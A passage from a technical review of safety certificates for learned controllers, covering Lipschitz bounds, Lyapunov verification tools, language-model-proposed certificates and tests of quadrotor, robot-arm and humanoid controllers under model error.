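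The safe controller can keep the vehicle inside the safe set even if the model is wrong in some places. The safe set consists of nested level sets, like the contour lines around a hill. If the assumed range of model error is correct everywhere on one contour between the vehicle and the edge of the set, the controller can stop the vehicle from crossing that contour. A full check would calculate the probability that such a contour exists. Numerical methods could do this for only about 25 points at a time, so Fisac and colleagues also give a faster check of the current state alone. They describe this check as a useful heuristic that does not guarantee safety overall.

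In the experiment, a fan created a disturbance the quadrotor had not encountered before. With the monitor, the quadrotor detected the mismatch and stayed out of the affected area, but without it the disturbance could drive the quadrotor into the ground. The quadrotor also learned its task without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. This is direct evidence from a physical machine that a monitor can detect a violated error bound in time, but the experiment covered only one vehicle and one kind of disturbance.

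The monitor also assumes that the disturbance is drawn from the chosen Gaussian process and has a Lipschitz constant, which determines how long a correct range for the disturbance stays correct. For example, if the disturbance is 0.1 inside the edge of its range, the disturbance and that edge each change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and the state moves by at most 2 units per second, the range stays valid for at least 0.05 seconds, though it could fail sooner if the wind changes more sharply than assumed.

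Old data can also mask a new disturbance. Between kernel updates, new measurements change the mean of the Gaussian process, but its standard deviation depends only on where the measurements were taken. If 100 earlier measurements at one height showed no disturbance and ten new ones show 0.5, the estimate there moves only to about 0.05, and its standard deviation shrinks. The monitor's measure of confidence in the model may therefore rise just after the wind has changed. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that recent measurements count for more.

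## Computer proofs about learned Lyapunov functions

No amount of measurement can prove an error bound for a real machine, but a computer can prove statements about the policy and the Lyapunov function because the designer can read every weight in them. These proofs can cover every state, including those nobody has sampled.

### The product of the layers

The simplest upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' largest stretch factors, or norms. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and usually applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

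The product of the layers' norms can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. For example, a network with two inputs might multiply them by diag(2, 0.5), apply a ReLU, and then multiply by diag(0.5, 2). Both matrices have norm 2, so the product is 4. But the network leaves positive coordinates unchanged and sets negative ones to 0, so its true constant is 1.

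Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by its norm, which programs usually estimate by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the error after T rounds as proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)ᵀ, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest stretch factors. The estimate can be too low but never too high, so the normalised layer can still stretch a vector by a factor slightly above 1. For diag(2, 1.8), one round from an even starting vector gives 1.91 instead of 2. The normalised layer then has a norm of 1.05, and the product of the norms of three such layers is 1.14. Computing the norms of the finished network accurately removes this error and takes almost no time for the small networks common in control.

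### Tighter bounds and exact values

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, get closer to the true constant with LipSDP. If the input of a ReLU changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b·(a − b) is never negative. LipSDP weights each neuron's product and looks for the weights that prove the smallest Lipschitz constant. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem with reliable solution methods.

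In the example above, suppose the first coordinate changes by d. The neuron's input changes by 2d, its output by some b, and the network's output by b/2. With a suitable weight,

d² − (b/2)² = ½·b·(2d − b) + (d − b/2)²

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input. The second coordinate has a similar identity, and LipSDP returns the true constant of 1. A variant that uses one weight for the whole layer needs less computation but returns 2.125.

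LipSDP with a separate weight for each neuron took 5 seconds for a layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes such methods as much less scalable than the product of the layers' norms. The slower scaling matters little for small controllers like that of Berkenkamp and colleagues, whose policy had 64 hidden neurons.

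A third variant, LipSDP-Network, also couples pairs of neurons, and its theorem is false. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) built a two-neuron network that closely follows a cosine curve and has a Lipschitz constant just under 1. The theorem would certify any positive number, however small, as an upper bound on that constant. The two variants without coupling remain valid.

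*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) introduces LipMIP, a program for this calculation. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, so its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope over all possible patterns of active neurons. With 60 hidden neurons there can be about 10¹⁸ patterns. LipMIP searches them with a mixed-integer solver, which can usually exclude most of them in groups. The time still grows exponentially in the worst case, and Jordan and Dimakis prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation.

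They compared methods on small networks trained on images of handwritten digits and on artificial data:

| Method | Result | Error, digits | Time, digits | Error, artificial data | Time, artificial data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of norms | Upper limit | +213% | Under 0.001 s | +997% | Under 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | Upper limit | +114% | 21 s | +39% | 2.7 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 69 s | 0 | 39 s |
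| Steepest slope at random points | Lower limit | −42% | 0.3 s | −33% | 0.3 s |

The comparison puts the first two methods at a disadvantage because they cover all inputs, while the exact values are for a limited box. The product also includes a factor for converting between two ways of measuring distance. In the last row, sampling underestimates the constant by a third or more even though the function is a known network, so sampling is no safer for unknown dynamics.

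### Squared outputs

Many Lyapunov functions V square the output φ of a network so that V cannot be negative. The slope of φ² is 2φ times the slope of φ, so it grows with the output. If φ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, V has a constant of at most 6 where |φ| stays below 3, and at most 60 where it stays below 30. If φ is unbounded, V has no finite constant over all states.

A valid Lipschitz bound for such a V therefore has to be stated for a bounded set of states. If φ is zero at the goal and has Lipschitz constant L, then within a distance r of the goal |φ| is at most L·r, and V has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2L²·r. For the traffic controller of Chandra and colleagues, whose V is of this kind, the set would have to limit congestion. Alternatively, φ can end in a layer with bounded output, such as tanh, which keeps |φ| below 1 everywhere.

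### Searching for counterexamples

A Lipschitz constant helps prove the decrease condition, but if the dynamics are given by a known formula, a computer can try to prove the condition directly.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) does this by alternating between a learner and a falsifier. The learner trains the policy and V by gradient descent to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. The falsifier then searches the whole region for a state where V is not positive or does not fall. Any state it finds is added to the training samples, and the learner runs again. The loop ends when the falsifier proves that no such state exists.

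The falsifier is dReal, a satisfiability solver, which checks whether a formula has a solution. Here the formula describes a counterexample to the condition. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the condition holds at every state searched. Otherwise, it returns that a slightly relaxed version of the formula has a solution. That solution may not violate the original condition, but it does no harm as an extra training sample.

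The search leaves out a tiny ball around the goal, where V and its rate of change are so close to zero that rounding errors matter. Chang and colleagues regard disturbances of that size as physically insignificant. They certified policies for landing a drone, steering a wheeled vehicle along a path and balancing a jointed robot. The *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) reports that the certified region was in some cases 600% larger than for a standard linear controller.

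### Bounds and branching

A program can prove a statement about infinitely many states by calculating bounds that hold over a whole box of them. Take ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x². V then changes at the rate −2x² + 2x⁴. For x between 0.5 and 0.7, the first term is at most −0.5 and the second at most about 0.48. Their sum is below zero, so V falls at every state in that interval. Between 0.7 and 0.9, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.33. Because this is above zero, it doesn't show whether V falls throughout the interval, so the program splits the interval in half. The half from 0.7 to 0.8 passes, while the other half gives 0.03 and passes after one more split.

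Interval bounds hold for every point in a box, so unlike a test at grid points, they leave no gaps to cover with a Lipschitz constant. They are loose because they bound the two terms separately, as if x could differ between them. Newer verifiers such as α,β-CROWN enclose each curved function in the network between two straight lines and carry these lines through the layers. This keeps some of the connection between the terms, so fewer splits are needed. Wei and colleagues write that plain interval bounds are often useless on large domains. Their verifier also uses limits on how fast the slope changes, which their network design makes available. Halving the box's width cuts the uncertainty from such a limit to a quarter, but only halves the uncertainty from a Lipschitz constant.

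Splitting a box in half along each state variable produces four boxes for a system with two variables, 64 for six and 4,096 for twelve. This exponential growth is the main obstacle to proofs for larger systems.

### How large a system can be

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trains policies for systems with two to twelve state variables. Zubov's theorem, which gives the method its name, describes a function that is zero at the goal and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. The first stage trains V to match this function, using states on both sides of the estimated edge, and expands the training domain to include the paths of successful runs. The second stage is a counterexample loop like that of Chang and colleagues, but uses a quick gradient search instead of a solver. α,β-CROWN then attempts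 the proof.

The proof covers the states where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. It shows that no trajectory leaves the larger level set and that each one enters the smaller set and stays there. When the verifier finds a counterexample close to either level, it moves that level to exclude the counterexample and keeps the boxes it has already proved. The unproved set around the goal had less than 0.1% of the region's volume.

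| System | State variables | Result | Time with dReal | Time with α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Proof for the whole region outside the small set | 11 hours | 4 seconds |
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | Same | 28 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Same | No answer | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that the state never leaves one level set | None reported | 58 hours |
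| Two other aircraft models | 6 | No proof; gradient search found no counterexample | None reported | None reported |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No proof; over a million simulated runs converged | None reported | None reported |

The certified regions were between 2.3 and 6 times as large as the best earlier ones for the systems with two variables, and 330 times as large for the pole on a cart. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier methods worked in discrete time. For the planar quadrotor, the average region was about 150,000 times as large, but that figure is supported only by the gradient search. The 58-hour proof covered only the band where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. V falls throughout this band, so no trajectory can cross it outwards, but a trajectory in the region it encloses might never converge.

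The weaker checks in the table do not amount to a proof. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which proves a property, from falsification, which looks for a counterexample and guarantees nothing if it finds none. *PolarNet* (2026) describes gradient search as a faster but approximate substitute for a solver. When Li and colleagues stopped after the first stage, the policies for the pole on a cart and the planar quadrotor passed the simulation test in every training run, yet gradient search found violations of the Lyapunov condition in every one. The policies may well have been stable, but the certificates were false. The search also kept finding violations for the twelve-variable quadrotor, even after long training.

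### Certificates proposed by language models

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, October 2026) uses a language model to propose the certificate as a short formula instead of a trained network. For a controlled system, the model also proposes the policy. A program turns the proposal into a list of inequalities to be proved and tests them on sampled states. Those that pass go to satisfiability solvers, with 30 seconds for each inequality, or to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A language model writes the Lean proof and revises it when the checker reports an error, but it cannot change the statement to be proved. If any inequality remains unproved, the first model receives the counterexamples and error reports and proposes a new certificate, up to a total of five certificates.

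One example shows why Lean helps. The task was to keep a two-variable system that starts near the origin out of an unsafe disc further away. The model proposed a certificate whose boundary is the unit circle, which separates the two areas. The last inequality, which rules out crossing the circle outwards, contained a cosine over an unbounded domain. Only one of the four solvers accepted such an input, and it timed out. The Lean proof took three attempts and is short. On the circle, the policy pushes the state inwards by at least 1, the interaction between the variables reduces this by at most 0.7, and the cosine term is never negative. The net inward push is at least 0.3, so the state cannot cross.

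Cao and colleagues tested the method on 105 systems, 25 of them with five or more state variables. The tasks included proving stability and proving that a system stays within safe limits. The method produced complete proofs for 81 systems, compared with 57 using only solvers and 60 using only Lean. In those 81 proofs, solvers proved 253 of the 296 inequalities and Lean proved the other 43. The whole run took 2.5 hours.

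Cao and colleagues also reran five earlier tools on the 51 systems that at least one of the tools could handle. The tools certified 19 by their own standards. When the usual allowances were removed, such as leaving out a neighbourhood of the goal or accepting dReal's inconclusive answer as a success, only 11 of the 19 certificates still passed. Four of the other eight failed only because the solver could not exclude a counterexample, so they may still be valid. "Formally verified" evidently covers proofs of different strictness. The new method certified 40 of the 51 systems under the strict conditions.

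### The equations given to the verifier

All these proofs concern the equations given to the solver. The weak motor in Li and colleagues' pendulum can supply 1.02 times the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal rod, just enough to lift it from that position. If the real weight were 3% heavier, the motor could not lift the rod, but the solver's result would not change because the formula would still contain the old mass.

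The policy can also introduce errors, because at the goal it must apply exactly the action that holds the system still. Li and colleagues found that the published code of Chang and colleagues forces this action to zero for the path-following vehicle, which needs a different value. They also found that one of another group's trained controllers applied 0.37 instead of zero to a frictionless mass already at rest at its target, pushing the mass away. In both cases the goal is not an equilibrium, so the claimed convergence to it fails. A search that leaves out a ball around the goal can miss this error if the system's real resting point is inside the ball.

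To cover a range of possible machines, a designer can add an unknown error w to the equations and prove the decrease for every w up to some size e. With ẋ = −x + x³ + w and V = x², the worst w adds 2|x|·e to the rate of change of V:

| Assumed error bound e | Where V is certain to fall |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Between 0 and 1 |
| 0.1 | Between 0.10 and 0.95 |
| 0.3 | Between 0.34 and 0.79 |
| 0.4 | Nowhere |

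As the error grows, the certified region shrinks from the outside, and the state converges only to an expanding neighbourhood of the goal. Above an error of about 0.385, there is no certificate. The region loses more of its volume when there are more state variables. For example, a region that shrinks to 0.79 of its width in each of six directions keeps less than a quarter of its volume.

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, apply this idea to a learned model. They train a network on measurements of the dynamics and require V to fall under the model by more than

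M·((K_f + K_φ)·d + a)

where M is the steepest slope of V, a is the largest model error at any sample, and d is the greatest distance from any state and action to the nearest sample. K_φ is the Lipschitz constant of the model and K_f that of the true dynamics. The bracket limits the model error between samples, since neither function can change by more than its constant times d on the way from the nearest sample. dReal then proves the stricter condition.

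For the equation above, K_φ is 2 on the interval from −1 to 1. With K_f = 2.5, d = 0.02 and a = 0.01, the error bound is 0.1, and the proof covers states up to 0.95. If the true K_f is 12.5, the error between samples can reach 0.3. V could then rise at some states between 0.79 and 0.95, which the proof covers, even though dReal's check was correct.

Zhou and colleagues report that their certified regions for an oscillator, a pendulum and a path-following vehicle were "comparable" to those computed from the actual dynamics. The margin therefore did little to shrink the regions in these cases, but all three systems are small enough to sample densely. With every variable scaled to lie between −1 and 1, reducing d to 0.02 on a regular grid would take about 660,000 samples for a pendulum with one motor and more than 10¹⁷ for the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables and two rotors.

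Zhou and colleagues measure a in their formula and assume that K_f is known. They can prove M with dReal. K_φ should also be provable, but they name LipSDP-Network as their method, the variant of LipSDP that Pauli and colleagues had disproved two years earlier. If Zhou and colleagues used it in its original form, their K_φ may be too small.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gets its equations from data in another way, by fitting a combination of chosen functions to recorded motion. Its example is an iron ball held up by a magnet, with three state variables. The solver dReal confirmed that the fitted dynamics satisfy the Lyapunov conditions throughout the region searched. The result holds for a real ball only if the chosen functions can describe its motion and the recordings are accurate enough, neither of which dReal can check.

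## Tests with a wrong model and on physical robots

A solver cannot verify that its equations describe the real machine. Some researchers therefore test the finished controller in settings where they know the equations are wrong, either in a simulator with altered physics or on a physical robot. A certificate covers only the model errors that its proof allows for. When a test involves other errors, the result shows how well the controller performs, but not whether the proof is correct.

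All but one of the studies below use a Lyapunov function or something closely related. The exception, a deployment on a humanoid robot and a small drone, is evidence about safe learning in general.

### A multicopter with wind, delay and the wrong mass

Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, apply Perkins and Barto's idea to a simulated quadrotor. They build 81 controllers that share one Lyapunov function V, and a learning program picks one every tenth of a second. V stays below a fixed limit whichever controller the program picks. The controllers use the quadrotor's equations to turn a desired motion into thrust and torques. The proof assumes zero model error, so those equations must match the vehicle exactly, with no delay and no motor at its limit.

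In the tests, the quadrotor flies just over a metre to a new position and hovers there. A run is safe if the vehicle stays at least 15 centimetres above the ground, strays no more than 6 metres sideways and tilts no more than 60 degrees. It is on time if the vehicle reaches the target within 3.66 seconds. Tsai and colleagues fixed all their training choices before flying the 40 test scenarios. They trained the program five times, so each learned policy has 200 runs per condition, while a fixed controller from the same library has 40.

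| Condition | Certified library, learned choice: safe / on time | Certified library, fixed controller: safe / on time | Uncertified library, learned choice: safe / on time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct model | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Wrong mass, inertia and actuator strength | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 6.5% |
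| Sensor noise | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Delay of 60 ms | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 81.5% |
| Mismatch, noise, delay and 1.5 m/s wind together | 100% / 12.5% | 100% / 10% | 0% / 0% |

The uncertified library also has 81 controllers, each stable on its own, but Tsai and colleagues' program found no Lyapunov function shared by all of them. Wind of up to 3 m/s caused no unsafe runs, although no policy was on time at 3 m/s. No policy stayed safe with a 100-millisecond delay. Tsai and colleagues state that their results "do not extend the ideal-model certificate to delayed or mismatched dynamics".

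In the first four rows, the uncertified library is as safe as the certified one, so those rows give no evidence that the certificate helped. The rows with delay show a large difference, but the certified controllers also correct position errors less strongly, at no more than 2.1 times the nominal strength, compared with up to 6.6 times for the uncertified ones. Strong corrections based on old measurements tend to overshoot, so the milder controllers might have stayed safe under the delay even without a shared Lyapunov function.

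The tests with altered physics also begin near the centre of the certified region. V starts at no more than 0.11% of its limit, and because V grows with the square of the error, an initial error 29 times as large would still be inside the region. Tsai and colleagues started 700 other runs closer to the edge, some at 90% of the limit, and V never exceeded the limit, but those runs used the correct model.

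### What a run without failures proves

If a controller fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 runs. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

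Tsai and colleagues ran five trained policies on the same 40 scenarios, so their 200 runs are not independent. If the scenario alone decides whether a run fails, the 200 runs are only as informative as 40, and the limit is about 7%. The correct limit is probably between the two figures.

The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. All 200 runs were safe at a delay of 60 milliseconds, but none were safe at 100 milliseconds. An engineer could not have predicted those failures from the number of safe runs at 60 milliseconds.

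### A lighter quadrotor and a heavier one

In *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) record 24 episodes of each simulated task, fit a linear model of the tracking error to that data, and derive a Lyapunov function W from the model. They then train the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, and add a penalty on actions that do not lower W enough under the model.

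To judge whether the model is good enough, they divide the largest change that a permitted action can make to the next state by the root-mean-square error of the model's predictions on an episode left out of the fit, with both measured on the scale of W. They call the certificate supported if this ratio is at least 1 for every left-out episode. The lowest ratios were 3.6 and 7.2 on the two quadrotor tracking tasks and 1.14 on a cart-pole task. An earlier set of recordings, in which the quadrotor episodes lasted less than a second on average, had given ratios as low as 0.35.

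A ratio of 3.6 means the strongest action moves the state by 3.6 times the typical prediction error. The ratio does not rule out an error that large, which could cancel the action. Kushwaha and Biron call the ratio "a diagnostic and not a uniform bound on the model error".

On the task of flying a vertical circle, no permitted action could lower W at the chosen rate, even under the model, in 54 to 67% of the states the policy visited after the initial phase of training. In those states, the penalty only pushes the policy toward roughly the best available action, which may let W rise.

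Kushwaha and Biron then tested ten trained policies under physics not used in training, with 19 episodes each, or 190 per condition. On the circle task, the failure rate was 15% with the original physics. It fell to 1% when the vehicle was 5% heavier with 20% more inertia, and to zero in a steady crosswind and downdraft. When the vehicle was 5% lighter, it rose to 64%. The circle touches the upper limit of the permitted space, so anything that pushes the vehicle down moves it away from that limit. Anyone who tested only extra weight and wind would have concluded that the policy was more reliable with the wrong model than with the right one. Soft actor-critic without the penalty showed the same pattern, with failure rates of 19%, zero, zero and 83% in the same order of conditions.

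They also apply conformal prediction to the finished policies, without using the model's predictions. They run 19 new episodes with each policy and record the largest value of (Wₜ₊₁ − 0.05)/Wₜ in each episode, where t is the time step and 0.05 is an allowance. With 95% probability, the largest value in another new episode is no higher than ρ, the largest of the 19. If ρ is below 1, W eventually stays below about 0.05/(1 − ρ).

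On the task of hovering in a vertical plane, ρ was about 0.98 for nearly every method, including plain soft actor-critic. This gives a guaranteed level of 2.5, while W averaged 1 in the recordings used to fit the model, so the certificate allows a fairly large error. On the tracking tasks, nearly every ρ was 1 or more, often because an episode failed. Kushwaha and Biron treat ρ as a diagnostic and write that none of their results guarantees the stability of the plant, the system the policy actually controls.

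The current version of the paper replaces four earlier versions and withdraws several of their conclusions. One reason is a software fault that could alter the simulated quadrotor when two simulators ran in the same process. The earlier experiments may therefore have contained an unintended model mismatch.

### A handstand in a wind tunnel

Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for their certificate in *ContractionPPO*. They train a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot to hold a handstand on a moving platform. Their certificate is a contraction metric, which is related to a Lyapunov function but measures the distance between two trajectories instead of the distance to a goal. If this distance always shrinks at a rate α, all trajectories converge. Training penalises violations of this condition at sampled states.

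Zinage and colleagues tested the physical robot in winds of 4.8, 6.4, 8.0 and 9.6 metres per second, none of which had occurred in training. The robot stayed within 0.8 metres of its starting point at every speed. They do not give the number of repetitions, so the 3/n rule cannot be used to set an upper limit on the failure rate. They also report 2,500 episodes with varied platform motion. They list no failures in their table, which would put the limit at 0.12%, but report in the text that 10% failed, which would be 250 episodes.

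They write that their first theorem extends stability from simulation to the real world, as long as the robot stays within the states covered in training. The theorem requires α, the rate of convergence, to be larger than a sum of constants that measure how strongly the robot, the policy and the metric respond to changes. This cannot be right, because it makes fast convergence easier to prove than slow convergence. In the proof, α first appears with a plus sign but has a minus sign in the last line.

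The printed condition can hold even when trajectories move apart. For ẋ = x − x³ between −1 and 1, with a constant metric, the sum of constants is 4, so α = 5 satisfies the condition. But a trajectory that starts at 0.1 goes to 1, and one that starts at −0.1 goes to −1. With the sign corrected, the condition can never hold, because every term in the sum is zero or positive.

Their second theorem bounds the tracking error when disturbances are limited in size, but it assumes both contraction and the limit on the disturbances. Both theorems also assume smooth dynamics, which is doubtful for a robot whose feet strike a platform.

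The experiments still support the training method. Every episode failed when Zinage and colleagues replaced the learned metric with a fixed one, and 99% of episodes failed under standard training without a metric, according to the table.

### A robot arm and a car

A certificate can explicitly allow for model error. Kumar and Prakash (*Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) train a Franka arm to hand a stationery organiser to a seated person while varying its stiffness and damping. Earlier work by others used a Lyapunov argument to derive two inequalities that keep such an arm stable, and the new method generates only stiffness and damping schedules that satisfy them. So every trial during learning is stable if the arm's equations are exact.

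Kumar and Prakash account for inexact equations by combining model error, sensor noise and similar effects into one unknown force. If that force never exceeds some limit, and the schedules satisfy the inequalities with a margin, the tracking error eventually stays within a radius proportional to the limit. At a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, for example, a constant unknown force of 2 newtons shifts the arm's resting point by 2 centimetres. Kumar and Prakash assume that a limit exists. Their theorem holds even if its value is unknown, but an engineer needs the value to calculate how far the arm may stray. The margin is not guaranteed either, because the method reduces it, to zero if necessary, when a motor would otherwise exceed its torque limit.

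Their experiment on the physical arm shows that a certified schedule can carry out the handover. The experiment does not measure the unknown force, so the theorem's premise remains an assumption.

*Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) combines a certificate with physical tests of learned steering. Its policies imitate an existing controller, which is closely related to reinforcement learning but not an example of it. The certificate uses a Lyapunov function and inequalities that limit what the network can do. All six policies met the certificate's conditions, with margins from 0.021 to 0.036. These margins are eigenvalues of a matrix and do not directly measure how much error in the car's model is allowed.

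### Certificates from recorded trajectories

A certificate computed from the motion of a real machine would not need a model. *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Zhe Shen, 2025) proposes this for systems whose controller is unknown. It uses a neural network to search for a quadratic function V of the tracking error and its rate of change that satisfies V̇ ≤ ε, where ε is the smallest non-negative constant that fits all the samples.

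Any finite recording satisfies this condition for some ε, because ε can be set to the largest observed V̇. The condition also allows V to grow forever. In Shen's first example, V is roughly 0.24 times the squared error, and ε is 4.9. An error that grows as 4√t has no upper limit, but it meets the condition because it raises V by only about 3.9 per unit of time. The standard definition of stability under disturbances, which Shen cites, prevents this with a term that forces V down when the error is large, but the simplified condition omits that term.

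The data come from a 2024 Scandinavian Airlines flight that lost altitude over Greenland. The method found a certificate V for a normal part of the flight and for the period up to the start of the incident. Training diverged on the incident itself. Shen acknowledges that failing to find a certificate does not prove instability. The paper reports that the certificate disappeared within 60 seconds of the abnormal descent, but the data had one sample every 30 seconds, so this result rests on two or three new samples.

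A companion paper, *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Zhe Shen, 2025), presents the same method for robots without testing it on one.

### A humanoid and a drone without a Lyapunov certificate

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a Crazyflie drone to avoid moving obstacles. They then moved policies from simulation to the physical robots without further training. Like Chow and colleagues' method, theirs limits the expected cost of unsafe states, but it needs no Lyapunov function to do so. The drone's reward does include a Lyapunov function, to encourage it to hover at the target.

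Each update starts from the step PPO would take and changes it if the estimated safety cost would become too high. The theorem limits how far the true cost can exceed its threshold during training if each update uses enough simulated runs. Mestres and colleagues say their experiments do not meet all of the theorem's conditions, because they used too few runs and did not keep to the limit on step size. They also have no tight bounds on the bias in their estimates, and they tightened the height limit in the crawling task during training, which the analysis does not directly cover. They add that the guarantees are "loose compared to the safety achieved in practice".

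The published settings show how loose the guarantee is. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights and went through about 6,000 updates. Suppose that no coordinate of the estimated safety gradient exceeds 1, the permitted sampling error is 0.1, and the guarantee should hold for the whole training with 90% probability. The formula then requires about 800 million runs per update. The experiment used 4,096 simulated robots, each for 24 steps of a 500-step episode. Even with 800 million runs, the theorem would only guarantee that the cost exceeds its threshold by no more than about 250, which is no restriction because the discounted cost of an episode cannot exceed 100.

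In simulations with five training seeds, the method broke the safety limits much less often than PPO without a safety term. On the squatting task, PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe, though the right penalty varied greatly between tasks. The physical drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, but the description of these flights doesn't include the number of attempts.

### Conservative bounds or mild tests

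When a controller works although its proof does not apply, one explanation is that the bounds are conservative. A proof has to allow for errors that all point in the worst direction, which real errors seldom do, so the controller can tolerate larger errors than the proof covers. The linear system of Shen, Wang and colleagues supports this explanation, because it settled more than 500 times closer to its target than their certificate guaranteed. So does the simulated pendulum of Berkenkamp and colleagues, whose certified region was correct despite a β of only 2. The certificate of Tsai and colleagues allows no delay, yet their quadrotor tolerated 60 milliseconds.

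The other explanation is that the tests were mild. The heavily damped pendulum from the first section shows how much it matters whether the error keeps the same direction. Its policy reduces the angle to nine tenths of its previous value at each step. If the model error is always 0.03 radians in the same direction, the angle settles at 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees. If the error has the same size but a random sign at each step, the angle typically stays within about 4 degrees. A test with random noise would therefore make this controller look four times as accurate as it is under a steady push. Kushwaha and Biron's test with a heavier quadrotor is an even clearer example of a mild test, because the disturbance helped.

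A controller may complete its test runs without failure because its bounds are conservative, because the tests were mild, or both. If the bounds are conservative, the controller should also cope with somewhat larger errors and with starting points further out. If the tests were mild, the first steady disturbance in the wrong direction may cause a failure. Counting the runs without failure is not enough to tell which explanation applies.

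A better test would increase the disturbance until the controller fails, as Tsai and colleagues did with delay. Fisac and colleagues also tested a quadrotor in conditions its model did not cover, by flying it near a fan, but there a monitor had to detect the mismatch. For a Lyapunov certificate, the most informative runs would start near the edge of the certified region, apply a model error of known size in the direction that raises V most, and record when V first fails to fall. Tsai and colleagues started near the edge with the correct model and near the centre with the wrong one. None of these studies reports a test that starts near the edge with a wrong model.
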